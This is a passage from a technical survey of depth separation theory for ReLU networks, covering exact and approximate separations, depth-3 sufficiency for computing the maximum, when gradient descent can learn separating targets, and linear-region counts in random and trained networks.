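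At depth 4, the construction needs a constant times d⁴ neurons, and d⁴ is 810,000 for 30 inputs. With the fewest parities that the proof's probability estimate allows, the hidden layers have about 9.3 million neurons. This is slightly more than the theorem's lower bound for depth 3, so 30 inputs are not quite enough to demonstrate a gap. With 40 inputs, the construction needs about 29 million neurons, while the lower bound for depth 3 rises to 6.9 billion.

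### Inputs too large to read in binary

This construction makes the target exponentially steep. Safran stretches the inputs until the target's Lipschitz constant is 1, without changing the width or the error. All the inputs then lie at a distance of 2^(Θ((k−1)d³)) from the origin. For d = 30 and k = 3, that distance has more than 16,000 decimal digits, while the largest number in standard double-precision arithmetic has 309.

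The distribution therefore violates Vardi and Shamir's first assumption, since a box of polynomial size contains no inputs once d is large. It meets their other conditions. In particular, the density of any coordinate given the others is at most 1/8.

The proof breaks at the conversion to binary. The last digit of a number with d³ digits flips exponentially many times along the number line. A network of constant depth and polynomial width has only polynomially many pieces along a line, so it cannot compute that digit. Shrinking the inputs back into the unit cube does not help, because their density then becomes exponentially large.

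If the theorem held for inputs within a polynomial distance, with its other properties unchanged, it would imply new circuit lower bounds for every k ≥ 4, as the table shows. At k = 4 it would settle the problem of depth-2 circuits with arbitrary weights. At k ≥ 6 its proof could not be natural, unless the candidate pseudorandom functions are insecure. Safran considers separating depth 4 from depth 3 the most promising case to try, since no major circuit bound is known to follow from it. Two months later, Bortolotto and colleagues published a separation under Gaussian inputs, but it was again between depth 3 and depth 2.

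### An exact separation on the cube

For exact computation, Safran obtains an exponential gap between depths 4 and 3 without exponentially large inputs or slopes. The target is

g(x) = max(0, 1 − ‖x − Δ(x)‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates and Δ is a rescaled version of the earlier displacement. A depth-4 network whose hidden layers have widths of order d⁴, 2d and 1 computes g everywhere. Any depth-3 network that agrees with g throughout the cube (−1, 1)^d needs at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons in its first layer, which is about 18 million for d = 30. The slope of g is at most 2√d.

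Without the displacement, the function is max(0, 1 − ‖x‖₁). It has 2^(d−1) special points on the surface ‖x‖₁ = 1, where the last coordinate is 0 and each of the others is 1/(d − 1) or −1/(d − 1). In a suitable plane through each special point, the function looks like max(0, t − |z|), whose creases are three rays that meet at the point. As with max(0, x, y), no depth-2 network can equal the function near that point, because any crease of a depth-2 network that reaches the point continues straight through it.

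Every special point must therefore lie on a first-layer hyperplane of the depth-3 network. Otherwise the first layer would be affine near that point and could be merged into the second, leaving a depth-2 network there. The displacement puts the special points in general position, so each hyperplane contains at most d of them.

This result applies only to computing g exactly, not to approximating it. With uniform inputs, ‖x‖₁ is usually about d/2, but g is zero unless ‖x‖₁ is close to 1 or smaller. For d = 30, always predicting 0 gives an L2 error below 10⁻³², yet a depth-3 network needs 18 million neurons to compute g exactly.

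### Products of square roots

The lower bound of Krishnan and Mossel for functions of n bits uses arithmetic instead of geometry. Their main example multiplies together the square roots of the first n primes, leaving out every prime whose input bit is 0. With three bits the possible outputs are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30. A deep network processes one bit per layer. If a is the product so far, x the next bit, p the next prime and M a large enough number, then

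ReLU(a − Mx) + ReLU(a√p − M(1 − x))

equals a when x = 0 and a√p when x = 1.

A network of depth k and width w has on the order of w^k paths from an input or bias to the output. Multiplying the weights along each path gives a set of products that is the same for every input. The network's output for a given input is the sum of the products for the paths that start from a bias or an input equal to 1 and pass only through active neurons.

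The 2^n square roots are linearly independent over the rational numbers, meaning that none is a combination of the others with rational coefficients. Sums formed from w^k fixed numbers can include at most w^k linearly independent values, so w^k must be at least of order 2^n. The proof only counts paths, so it holds for weights of any size.

Rounding the outputs to any finite number of decimal places, however large, makes them all rational and so destroys their rational independence. Small threshold circuits compute the truncated product by adding logarithms and then exponentiating.

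Krishnan and Mossel show that a version with 0/1 outputs would be much harder to prove. Two ReLUs can replace a threshold gate, so if an explicit Boolean function needs more than constant depth in ReLU networks of polynomial width whose weights have polynomially many digits, it also needs more than constant depth in threshold circuits of polynomial size. Proving the latter for any explicit function is a central open problem. Their argument avoids the natural-proofs barrier because it concerns exact real values, which a Boolean truth table does not contain.

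### The maximum of n numbers

Whether depth beyond 3 lets ReLU networks of unlimited width compute anything new depends on whether depth 3 is enough to compute the maximum function. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs, with finitely many pieces, is a sum of terms of the form ±max(a₁, …, a_(d+1)), where each aᵢ is an affine function of the inputs. If depth 3 can compute every such maximum, it can therefore compute every such piecewise linear function.

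A network can compute the maximum of n numbers with ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers by taking the maximum of each pair, then repeating this on the results, as in a knockout tournament. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that no network can do it with fewer, so the maximum of five numbers would need three. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the conjecture in 2023 for networks with integer weights.

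It is false for general weights. In 2025, Bakaev and colleagues found a network with two hidden layers that computes the maximum of five numbers, and computer-assisted constructions later extended this to twelve. In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers are enough for the maximum of any number of inputs. Every ReLU network, however deep, therefore has an exact equivalent of depth 3.

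Their proof translates functions into polytopes. A polytope P corresponds to the function that takes x to the largest value of ⟨p, x⟩ over all points p in P. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex, the n-cornered generalization of a triangle. Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one polytope to every point of the other, and taking their maximum corresponds to taking the convex hull of the two polytopes together. A network with one hidden layer can build parallelepipeds, which are sums of line segments, and a second hidden layer can turn them into pyramids by adding an apex.

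Brunck and colleagues write the simplex as a combination of such pyramids with positive and negative coefficients, up to pieces of lower dimension, which they handle by induction. Cutting a polytope into pieces requires no extra layers, because the function of the whole can be obtained by adding and subtracting the functions of the pieces and their overlaps. The coefficients involve division by n!, so the result does not contradict the bound for integer weights.

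The collapse to depth 3 holds only when width is unlimited, and Safran's exact separation shows that the required width can be exponential. The known depth-3 networks for the maximum are enormous. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit one, found by proof search in Lean with the AI coding agents Claude Code and Codex. For ten inputs, its two hidden layers have 56 and about 1.25 trillion neurons. The tournament network needs four hidden layers, each with at most 15 neurons.

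The lower bounds for computing the maximum are far smaller, so it is unclear whether depth 3 needs such a width. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proves that computing the maximum of d numbers exactly at depth k requires width at least of order d^(1 + 1/(2^(k−2) − 1)), for k from 3 up to log₂(log₂ d). The bound is of order d² at depth 3 and d^(4/3) at depth 4.

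Approximating the maximum at depth 3 is easy by comparison. For inputs between 0 and 1 and a large number K, let the second hidden layer contain one neuron for each input xᵢ,

max(0, xᵢ − K·Σⱼ max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)),

and add up their outputs. The neuron for the largest input returns that input, and every neuron whose input is smaller by more than 1/K returns 0. The sum can be wrong only when the two largest inputs are within 1/K of each other. With ten uniform inputs and K = 10⁹, the L2 error is below one millionth, and the network has 100 neurons in its first hidden layer and ten in its second.

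## Whether gradient descent can learn the separating functions

Mathematicians proved all the upper bounds so far by writing down the weights of a deep network by hand. Practitioners instead start from random weights and improve them by gradient descent. At each step, gradient descent computes the gradient, which lists the derivative of the average error with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Even when a small deep network can compute a target exactly, gradient descent may fail to find its weights because the gradient does not point towards them.

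### The gradient of a fast wave

The triangle wave mⁿ has 2ⁿ linear pieces of width h = 2^−n. Subtracting its mean gives s(x) = mⁿ(x) − 1/2. On a piece with centre c, s(x) equals (x − c)/h or its negative, so s integrates to zero over each piece.

Now let g be any function with Lipschitz constant L. Replacing g(x) by g(x) − g(c) leaves the integral of g·s over the piece unchanged, and |g(x) − g(c)| is at most L|x − c|. In absolute value, the integral is therefore at most

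L·∫ (x − c)²/h dx = L·h²/12.

Adding up the 1/h pieces gives

|E g(x)s(x)| ≤ L·h/12 = L/(12·2ⁿ).

Suppose that a network N is learning the wave by minimising the L2 error, and let g be the derivative of its output with respect to one weight. The derivative of the error with respect to that weight is

2·E (N(x) − 1/2)g(x) − 2·E s(x)g(x).

The first term is the gradient that training would follow if the target were the constant 1/2. Only the second term depends on the wave, and it is at most L/(6·2ⁿ). For n = 60 and L = 100, this bound is about 1.4 × 10^−17, smaller than the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic for numbers near 1. As long as g stays this smooth, gradient descent moves toward the constant 1/2 and then stops improving.

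In a ReLU network, g can jump where a neuron switches on, but a jump of height J adds at most J/(8·2ⁿ) to the correlation, because the integral of s from any point to the end of the interval is at most h/8.

The bound is not an obstacle near the exact solution, where g itself oscillates as fast as the wave, but this neighbourhood is tiny. An error of δ in the slope of the first tent shifts the input of the remaining tents by up to δ/2. For n = 20, the remaining tents produce teeth about 4 × 10^−6 wide, so an error of 10^−5 in that slope shifts some inputs by more than the width of a tooth.

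### Fractal distributions

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, study targets with detail at many scales, where they can choose how much the finest detail matters. They start with a cube and r affine maps, each of which shrinks the cube into a separate copy inside itself. Applying the maps n times gives a set K_n of rⁿ tiny pieces. The Cantor set is the simplest example. Each round removes the middle third of every interval, so n rounds leave 2ⁿ intervals of length 3^−n.

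A fractal distribution draws half its examples from K_n, with label +1, and half from outside it, with label −1. If the positive examples keep a small distance from the boundary, a ReLU network of depth 2n + 1 and width 5dr can label every example correctly. The network maps the r copies onto one another, as the tent map does with the two halves of the interval, and then processes them together. A network of depth t needs width at least (d/e)·r^(n/(td)) to label every example correctly.

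That lower bound applies to perfect classification. How close a shallower network can get depends on where the negative examples lie. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz describe this with an approximation curve P(j), the accuracy of a classifier that answers +1 on K_j and −1 elsewhere. The curve starts at P(0) = 1/2 and ends at P(n) = 1. If a five-level Cantor distribution spreads its negative examples evenly over the gaps of all five rounds, the curve rises in equal steps, and detecting two levels gives 70% accuracy. In the "fine" distribution, every negative example lies in a gap from the last round. The curve then stays at 1/2 until the final level, and a shallow network of modest width can do only slightly better than chance.

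The authors prove that gradients vanish on fine Cantor distributions. Take a ReLU network of depth t and width k, with every bias equal to 1/2 and each weight drawn uniformly between −1/(2m) and 1/(2m), where m is the number of inputs to its neuron. Suppose that

n > n′ > ln(4tk²/δ)/ln(3/2).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the derivatives of the hinge loss are at most 5(P(n′) − 1/2) in absolute value for every weight and 3(P(n′) − 1/2) for every bias. On the fine distribution, P(n′) is 1/2, so the gradient is exactly zero even though the network mislabels half the examples.

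The intervals left after n′ rounds have a total length of (2/3)^n′, so the points where randomly initialised neurons switch on or off probably miss them all. The network's output is then a straight line on each interval. Under the fine distribution, each interval has equal numbers of positive and negative examples with the same average position, so their contributions to the gradient cancel.

For a network of depth 5 and width 100, with δ = 0.01, the fractal needs at least 43 levels. The theorem also covers only the exact gradient at the starting point. Gradients estimated from a sample are noisy, and the noise will move the weights. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that this movement is very unlikely to help because the loss is flat almost everywhere, but the theorem does not cover training after the weights have moved.

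### Five-level fractals in practice

Their experiments used fractals with only five levels, far fewer than the theorem requires. For each fractal, they drew 50,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. They trained networks for a million steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and recorded the best test accuracy reached during training.

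On a two-dimensional Cantor set with evenly spread negative examples, depth helped a great deal. Networks of width 400 with one, two, three, four and five hidden layers reached 74%, 87%, 93%, 97% and 98%. The authors then kept five hidden layers and moved the negative examples towards the finer levels. The table gives the best accuracy over widths from 10 to 400, in per cent:

| Fractal | Copies per round | Curve 1 (coarse) | Curve 2 | Curve 3 | Curve 4 | Curve 5 | Curve 6 (fine) |
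|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 3 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| 2D Cantor set | 4 | 99 | 97 | 91 | 93 | 76 | 78 |
| Pentaflake | 5 | 90 | 84 | 72 | 68 | 60 | 56 |
| Vicsek | 5 | 86 | 71 | 65 | 59 | 57 | 59 |

Guessing gives 50%. The Sierpinski triangle is the exception, perhaps because it makes three copies per round and so has only 243 pieces after five rounds, while the Cantor set has 1,024 and the last two have 3,125 each.

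Lack of capacity does not explain the drop in accuracy on the Cantor set, because the paper constructs a network with five hidden layers of width 160 that labels every example correctly. On the finest curve, trained networks reached 71% test accuracy at width 200 and 61% at width 400. Each figure is the best result from several runs, so if anything it overstates how well the networks did.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that, in general, if the best shallow network's accuracy is exponentially close to chance, gradient-based training of deep networks will also fail.

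### Weak approximation as a requirement

Two years later, Malach and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for depth 3. It covers a sequence of targets f₁, f₂, … on the cube [0, 1]^d, where the dimension d stays fixed and the inputs are uniform. Let α(n) grow faster than every polynomial, and suppose that no depth-3 ReLU network of width up to 2d·α(n)^d brings the hinge loss on fₙ below 1 − 1/α(n). Then T + 1 steps of gradient descent at learning rate η, on a network with p(n) parameters, lower the loss by at most

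21·L²·C²·max(1, η²)·√(d·p(n))·T²/α(n).

C is a bound on the target's values, and L describes how smooth the trained network is near its starting point. In a ball of radius at least 1/n around the initial weights, the network's output must have Lipschitz constant at most L as a function of the weights. The derivative with respect to each weight must also be at most L in size and have Lipschitz constant at most L as a function of the input. With high probability, deep networks with smooth activations satisfy these conditions under the standard Xavier initialisation, with L of order d. If the network's size, the learning rate and the number of steps are all polynomial in n, the loss barely changes.

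The proof generalises the calculation for the triangle wave. Let g be the derivative of the network's output with respect to some weight. Since g/L stays between −1 and 1, its hinge loss against labels of ±1 is 1 − E fₙ(x)g(x)/L. If g correlated noticeably with the target, g/L would therefore weakly approximate it. A wide enough depth-3 network can approximate any Lipschitz function, so it would weakly approximate the target too, which contradicts the assumption. The target therefore has almost no influence on any derivative.

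Simulating an arbitrary Lipschitz function also makes the required width exponential in d, so the theorem suits targets of fixed dimension. Malach and colleagues point out that only very steep targets can meet the condition, and they attribute the failure to that steepness. The proof excludes ReLU learners because their derivatives jump, though the authors expect it to extend to them.

They have a stronger reason for excluding stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can carry out any polynomial-time learning algorithm on a suitably designed network. An impossibility theorem for that case would need unproved assumptions from cryptography.

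For the triangle wave, the labels alternate between +1 and −1 on 2ⁿ strips of width 2^−n. Every network of width p and depth at most √n has a hinge loss of at least

1 − (4p)^√n/2ⁿ.

With n = 100, a network of depth 10 and width 10 improves on the constant function 0 by at most about 10^−14. Gradient descent therefore cannot even weakly learn the wave in polynomially many steps.

The theorem does not apply to the separations of depth 3 from depth 2, because depth-3 networks approximate those targets well. Daniely's target, a sine wave on two spheres, is not even weakly approximable at depth 2, although Malach and colleagues write that both it and Eldan and Shamir's target seem to be. When d = 100, the Funk–Hecke formula for averages over spheres shows that the parts of degree below 100 make up less than 10^−400 of the target's average square. It then follows from de la Salle's rank bound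 that a depth-2 network of modest width cannot usefully improve on a constant. Malach and colleagues left open whether training can learn Daniely's target or Eldan and Shamir's to high accuracy at depth 3.

They also study statistical-query algorithms, which use approximate averages over the data rather than individual examples. Almost every standard learning method has a statistical-query version. For ±1 labels, they prove that an efficient statistical-query algorithm can weakly learn a class of targets if and only if there is a fixed, polynomially long list of features whose linear combinations weakly approximate every target in the class.

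This rules out learning, even weakly, one family of functions that separates depth 3 from depth 2. Each function in the family is the inner product modulo 2 of two bit strings, restricted to an unknown subset of the positions. The subset must be unknown because an algorithm can "learn" any single known function by always returning it.

### Targets built on one simple quantity

The first positive results used targets that depend on the input only through one simple quantity, such as its length. Safran and Lee's *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2022) uses the indicator of a ball with radius between 1 and 2. The network has a hidden layer of random neurons and an output neuron that clips its weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1, which acts as a second nonlinear layer. Gradient descent adjusts only the output weights, and it reaches any error ε with polynomially many neurons,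 examples and steps. This holds for a broad family of rotationally symmetric input distributions. The theorem requires at least 12,000⁴ neurons, or about 2 × 10^16.

Under heavy-tailed inputs, any algorithm that outputs a depth-2 network needs exponential time to get below the earlier error threshold for balls, which is of order d^−4. For bounded inputs, each the sum of two random unit vectors, Safran and Lee bound the time that ordinary gradient descent needs at depth 2 to reach an error ε below 1/400. For fixed ε, the bound is d raised to a power of order 1/√ε, and it becomes exponential in d only when ε shrinks to about 1/d².

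Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, train both layers. Their target is the cone max(0, 1 − ‖x‖), and their algorithm is gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, applied to the exact average error. The first layer computes a single number,

F(x) = the average of ‖w‖·ReLU(⟨w, x⟩) over its neurons,

and the second layer applies ReLUs to that number. If the weight vectors w point equally in all directions, F(x) is a multiple of ‖x‖ by symmetry. The network therefore has roughly the right feature before training starts, and it mainly has to learn how the output depends on it.

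With finitely many neurons the symmetry is only approximate, and training could amplify the discrepancy exponentially. The proof controls this by splitting the loss into two parts. One is the error the network would have if F were exactly a multiple of ‖x‖, and the other measures how far F is from such a multiple. Reducing either part barely affects the other, so a polynomial number of neurons and a polynomial training time are enough to reach any accuracy. The claim that shallow networks fail relies on the earlier lower bound for the cone, which applies only to errors of order d^−6 under a heavy-tailed distribution. The tails are so heavy that the gradients are undefined unless the algorithm clips them.

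Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, used a separating target without rotational symmetry. The target is max(0, xᵀAx), where A is a suitable matrix and xᵀAx is a weighted sum of the products xᵢxⱼ. They kept the depth-3 network's first layer random, took one gradient step on the second layer, and then trained only the output weights.

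That single step finds a useful feature. Let h(x) be the list of first-layer outputs. The second-layer weights start at zero, so the gradient for each neuron is proportional to the average of f(x′)h(x′) over the training examples x′. After the step, the neuron's input at a new point x is proportional to the average of f(x′)·⟨h(x′), h(x)⟩, which is a smoothed copy of the target f dominated by its low-frequency part. For this target, the smoothed copy is close to xᵀAx, so the output layer only has to learn a function of one variable.

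For targets of the form g(xᵀAx), where x has d inputs and g is Lipschitz or a polynomial of fixed degree, about d² examples suffice if the first activation has no constant or linear part. With 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 examples. Nichani and colleagues put the number required by Safran and Lee's theorem at d^36, or 10^72. They also show that a depth-2 network needs superpolynomial width or weights to match the accuracy that training reaches on max(0, xᵀAx). That accuracy improves as d grows, so this proof also does not establish an exponential gap at constant accuracy.

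### A target with many levels

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved the first result of this kind that goes beyond depths 2 and 3. Each input is a uniformly random string of d entries, each 1 or −1. Every function of such a string is a weighted sum of monomials, which are products of distinct entries, such as x₁x₄x₇. Each monomial has average square 1 and is uncorrelated with every other monomial, so a target function's average square is the sum of its squared coefficients. Since xᵢ² = 1, the product of two monomials is another monomial.

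The targets are hierarchical staircase functions. Their definition builds a collection of monomials, starting with the single inputs. Each round adds every monomial of the target that is a product of at most D monomials already in the collection. If the collection eventually includes all the target's monomials, the target is a hierarchical staircase function with local degree D. Even when D is 2, the highest degree in the collection can double every round.

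The main example is the deep quadratic function. For d = 8 it is

f(x) = (1/√3)·[ (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈)/2 + (x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈)/√2 + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ ].

The four pairwise products contribute 4·(1/12) = 1/3 to the average square. The two products of four inputs contribute 2·(1/6) = 1/3, and the product of all eight contributes the last third. In general, d must be a power of two, and there are log₂ d levels. Level l has d/2^l monomials, each with squared coefficient 2^l/(d·log₂ d), so every level contributes 1/log₂ d of the total. The full family also allows any regrouping of the inputs at each level, and the learning algorithm is not given the target's grouping.

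The first level is a polynomial of degree 2. Approximating the function by this level alone leaves an L2 error of 1 − 1/log₂ d, which is 0.67 for 8 inputs and 0.9 for 1,024. The best constant has an error of 1, so the improvement is 1/log₂ d, which shrinks more slowly than any inverse power of d. A depth-2 ReLU network can compute this approximation exactly with d neurons, because x₁x₂ = |x₁ + x₂| − 1 when both inputs are 1 or −1. Shallow networks can therefore weakly approximate every deep quadratic function.

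### Climbing the levels

The learning algorithm trains one layer at a time. Each layer receives the original inputs and the monomials from the previous layer. It forms all products of at most D of these and gives each product a trainable weight. Coordinate descent adjusts the weights one at a time, each by gradient descent with the others held fixed, and resets any weight that ends up close to zero. The next layer receives the products whose weights were not reset.

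With d = 8 and D = 2, the first layer can use the inputs and their pairwise products. Of these, only x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈ correlate with the target, each with coefficient 0.29. The second layer can multiply these products together, and it learns the two products of four inputs, with coefficient 0.41. The third layer multiplies those two to get the product of all eight inputs, with coefficient 0.58.

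A layer can often build the same monomial in several ways. Training assigns the whole coefficient to the first copy it reaches, so later copies have nothing left to fit and their weights return to zero. Otherwise, duplicates would multiply from layer to layer and crowd out new features.

With 1,024 inputs, each layer tests about 2.1 million products out of 2^1024 possible monomials. Ren, Wang and Lee prove that polynomially many examples and steps are enough. For deep quadratic functions, their formula gives a sample size of order d^10, up to logarithmic factors.

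This differs a good deal from ordinary training. The products are built into the architecture, the layers never train together, and a special operation selects which features to keep. The authors name end-to-end gradient training of standard networks as the next goal.

### Why constant depth falls short

The lower bound covers networks with a constant number of hidden layers and polynomial width, with the main restrictions being on the weights and activations. The spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, must stay below a very small power of d, and the vector of output weights must have length at most 1. The activations must have bounded slope and curvature and extend to analytic functions on a strip of the complex plane around the real line. Sigmoid, tanh, softplus and GELU qualify, but ReLU does not because of its kink.

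Under these conditions, a polynomial of low degree can replace the whole network. The argument has four steps:

1. Flipping one input changes the hidden layers only slightly, because the weights and slopes are limited. A concentration inequality then shows that the value entering each neuron almost always stays close to its mean.
2. On an interval of half-width R, a Chebyshev polynomial of degree about R·log(R/ε) approximates a smooth activation to within ε. Chebyshev polynomials are a standard basis for approximating smooth functions on an interval.
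3. Putting these polynomials in place of the activations turns the network into one polynomial, whose degree is the product of the degrees used in the layers.
4. That polynomial has degree far below √d, so it has no correlation with any monomial of degree √d or more. It misses that part of the target completely.

The difficulty is the rare inputs that push some neuron outside its interval, where polynomials grow very fast. A layer leaves its intervals with probability about e^(−R²), but if all layers used the same R, the polynomial's degree would be at least R^L for L hidden layers. With two or more hidden layers, the polynomial's values on these rare inputs could outweigh their small probability. The proof therefore chooses the intervals from the last layer backwards, widening them at each earlier layer by enough to offset the degrees of all later layers.

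The theorem's lower bound on the root-mean-square error is 1/4, which corresponds to an L2 error of 1/16. For deep quadratic functions, the same proof gives almost 1/2, because more than half of the levels have degree at least √d.

The result is asymptotic. Even for one hidden layer with every constant set to 1, the bound on the polynomial's degree is of order (ln d)^12, which drops below √d only when d exceeds roughly 10^49.

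The limit on the weights is also essential. The single neuron

cos((π/2)·(d − x₁ − … − x_d))

equals the product x₁x₂⋯x_d, because every input of −1 adds π to the angle and flips the sign. The authors use small neurons of this kind to rewrite their trained network in a standard form with depth log₂ d + 4, which meets every condition of the lower bound except constant depth. But if the weight vector may have length (π/2)√d, one such neuron computes the top level directly, and d − 1 of them compute the whole deep quadratic function at depth 2. ReLUs can do it as well. A zigzag of s ReLUs applied to the sum of s inputs gives their product, so d·log₂ d neurons are enough, or 24 for d = 8.

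Depth-2 networks can therefore represent these targets with polynomial width and weights. Ren, Wang and Lee's lower bound separates deep networks from shallow ones whose weights stay small, as they are under standard random initialisations. It leaves open whether training could increase a shallow network's weights beyond the size the bound covers and reach one of these solutions.

### How the failures and successes fit together

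Malach and colleagues show that gradient descent fails on targets that shallow networks cannot weakly approximate, while Ren, Wang and Lee train a deep network on targets that norm-limited shallow networks cannot approximate closely. Shallow networks can weakly approximate deep quadratic functions, but norm-limited ones cannot approximate them closely. Shallow networks can capture 1/log₂ d of each function, and the deep network can start learning from that part.

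Deleting the first level removes this starting point. For d = 8, the remaining target has no correlation with any product of one or two inputs. The first layer would keep nothing, so the second layer would receive only the original inputs and keep nothing either. The algorithm would return the constant 0 at any depth. The triangle wave poses the same problem for ordinary gradient descent, since no smooth function correlates with it.

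However, weak approximation is not sufficient for learning the whole target. Ren, Wang and Lee give the example of a target that includes each of the d inputs on its own and one product of half of them. A linear function captures most of this target, but the product's degree is too high to build it up from a few inputs at a time. Finding the product when the subset is unknown means learning a parity on d/2 bits, which no efficient statistical-query algorithm can do. To learn the whole target, each level must be learnable from the one before.

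Nobody has proved the general claim that ordinary training of deep networks succeeds when shallow approximations provide a first step and each step leads to the next. It is an interpretation that fits all of these results, but the theorems themselves are narrower. Malach and colleagues' result on gradient descent needs a fixed input dimension, smooth activations and exact gradients. Their statistical-query theorem covers inputs of growing dimension, and the first level fits its condition well because the pairwise products form a list of only about d²/2 features. However, the theorem applies only to ±1 labels, while deep quadratic functions take many values. Ren, Wang and Lee's positive theorem covers only one layerwise algorithm.

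### Other hierarchical targets

Some more familiar functions are also hierarchical staircases. An addressing function uses k input bits to choose which of 2^k other bits to return. It is a sum of 4^k monomials, and each can be built by adding one address bit at a time. Decision trees that use each input at most once have a similar structure. Ren, Wang and Lee's algorithm can learn addressing functions in polynomial time, but their lower bound does not apply to these functions because the monomials have degree at most k + 1, which is only logarithmic in the number of inputs.

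*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies data from a random grammar, in which each high-level symbol expands into lower-level symbols over several rounds. The paper proves that a deep convolutional network can be trained efficiently to recover the labels. The claim that shallow networks fail on this data is still a conjecture. Ren, Wang and Lee also cite Daniely's *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) among the guarantees for truly deep hierarchies, and note that none of these earlier guarantees includes a lower bound for shallower networks.

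Other work measures the advantage of depth by the number of examples needed. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Dandi, Pesce, Zdeborová and Krzakala that deep networks trained by gradient descent need far fewer examples than any shallow model to learn hierarchical targets with Gaussian inputs. Tabanelli and colleagues replace gradient descent with a sequence of spectral estimators, one for each layer. As in the staircase results, their method first recovers intermediate features, then uses them to break a hard learning problem into easier ones.

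## How much trained networks oscillate

The separation theorems use deep networks with hand-chosen weights that make them oscillate about as often as their size allows. Networks with random weights, and networks trained on ordinary data, oscillate far less.

### One piece per neuron

A network with M ReLU neurons has at most 2^M linear pieces along a line through its input space. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that with random weights the expected number of pieces grows only in proportion to M.

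The proof counts the points where a neuron switches on or off. Let x move along the line, and let z(x) be the weighted sum that enters a neuron. The neuron switches where z(x) equals a threshold b, which is minus its bias. If b is random with density ρ, the chance of a switch between x and x + dx is |z′(x)|·ρ(z(x)) dx. Adding this up over all M neurons and a segment of length ℓ bounds the expected number of bends by

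M · ℓ · C_grad · C_bias,

where C_grad is a bound on the average size of z′ and C_bias is the largest value of the density. A neuron in the tenth layer contributes no more to this bound than a neuron in the first.

The weights and biases must have continuous distributions, and each bias must stay spread out even when all the other parameters are known. The slopes must also stay moderate, which is harder to guarantee in a deep, narrow network. Under the standard He initialisation (independent weights with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron), C_grad may grow exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. That sum is small in a wide network, but with 48 hidden layers of two neurons it is 24, and the theorem's bound is nearly uninformative. The theorem does not rule out the triangle wave, because the slopes of its neurons double from each layer to the next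 and so violate the slope condition.

In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick extended the bound to d inputs. For a network of M neurons, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TM)^d/d!, where T is a constant that depends on the slopes and biases. For the whole input space they expect about M^d/d! regions, which is what a single wide hidden layer of M neurons gives.

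With random weights, a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, 96 in total, has about 96 pieces along a line. With the right weights, each hidden layer can apply m^5, so the network computes the triangle wave m^15, which has 32,768 pieces. The same 96 neurons arranged in 48 hidden layers of two can compute m^48, which has about 2.8 × 10^14 pieces.

### What noise does to the wave

Hanin and Rolnick also added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of a network that computes a wave with 2^n teeth using 3n + 4 neurons. The number of linear pieces in its output fell sharply.

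Without noise, every piece of the wave passes through height 1/2, where the next tent splits it in two. Noise lowers some peaks and cuts off the bottoms of some valleys, and any piece that no longer reaches 1/2 does not split in the next layer.

With smaller perturbations, the number of linear pieces still grows exponentially. If every tent peaked at 0.95 instead of 1, the number would grow like 1.9^n instead of 2^n. But L2 error depends on where the teeth are, and even a tiny error in the first slope can move them by more than their width.

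### Counting during training

Training could in principle add the pieces that random weights lack. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, to test accuracies of 95 to 98%. They counted pieces exactly along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started very close to one piece per neuron, dipped early in training, then recovered. Over 20 passes through the data, it stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value.

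Digits may not need many pieces, so the second paper used tasks that do. The network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons was first trained to memorise MNIST images with partly random labels, and the number of pieces along a line rose only slightly above 96, the number of neurons. It was then trained to memorise random points in the plane with random binary labels. The expected count for two inputs is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The count rose with the number of points but never exceeded a small multiple of this, and with the most points the network essentially failed to learn. The folding construction of Montúfar and colleagues gives weights for which the same network has more than 34 million regions.

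Hanin and Rolnick conclude that depth may help optimisation more than expressivity, and their measurements support this for small networks. The theorem gives no guarantee after training starts, because the slopes may not stay moderate.

Exact counts from 2026 seem at first to disagree. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, counted every region inside the cube [−1, 1]^d after 5,000 passes through the data, and concluded that depth significantly boosts expressive capacity. But they added layers while holding the width fixed, which also adds neurons. Their tables include three networks with 64 neurons each, which allow a fairer comparison:

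| Hidden layers | Regions, 3 inputs | Regions, 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| one of 64 | 15,800 | 188,312 |
| two of 32 | 12,442 | 256,653 |
| four of 16 | 10,524 | 163,502 |

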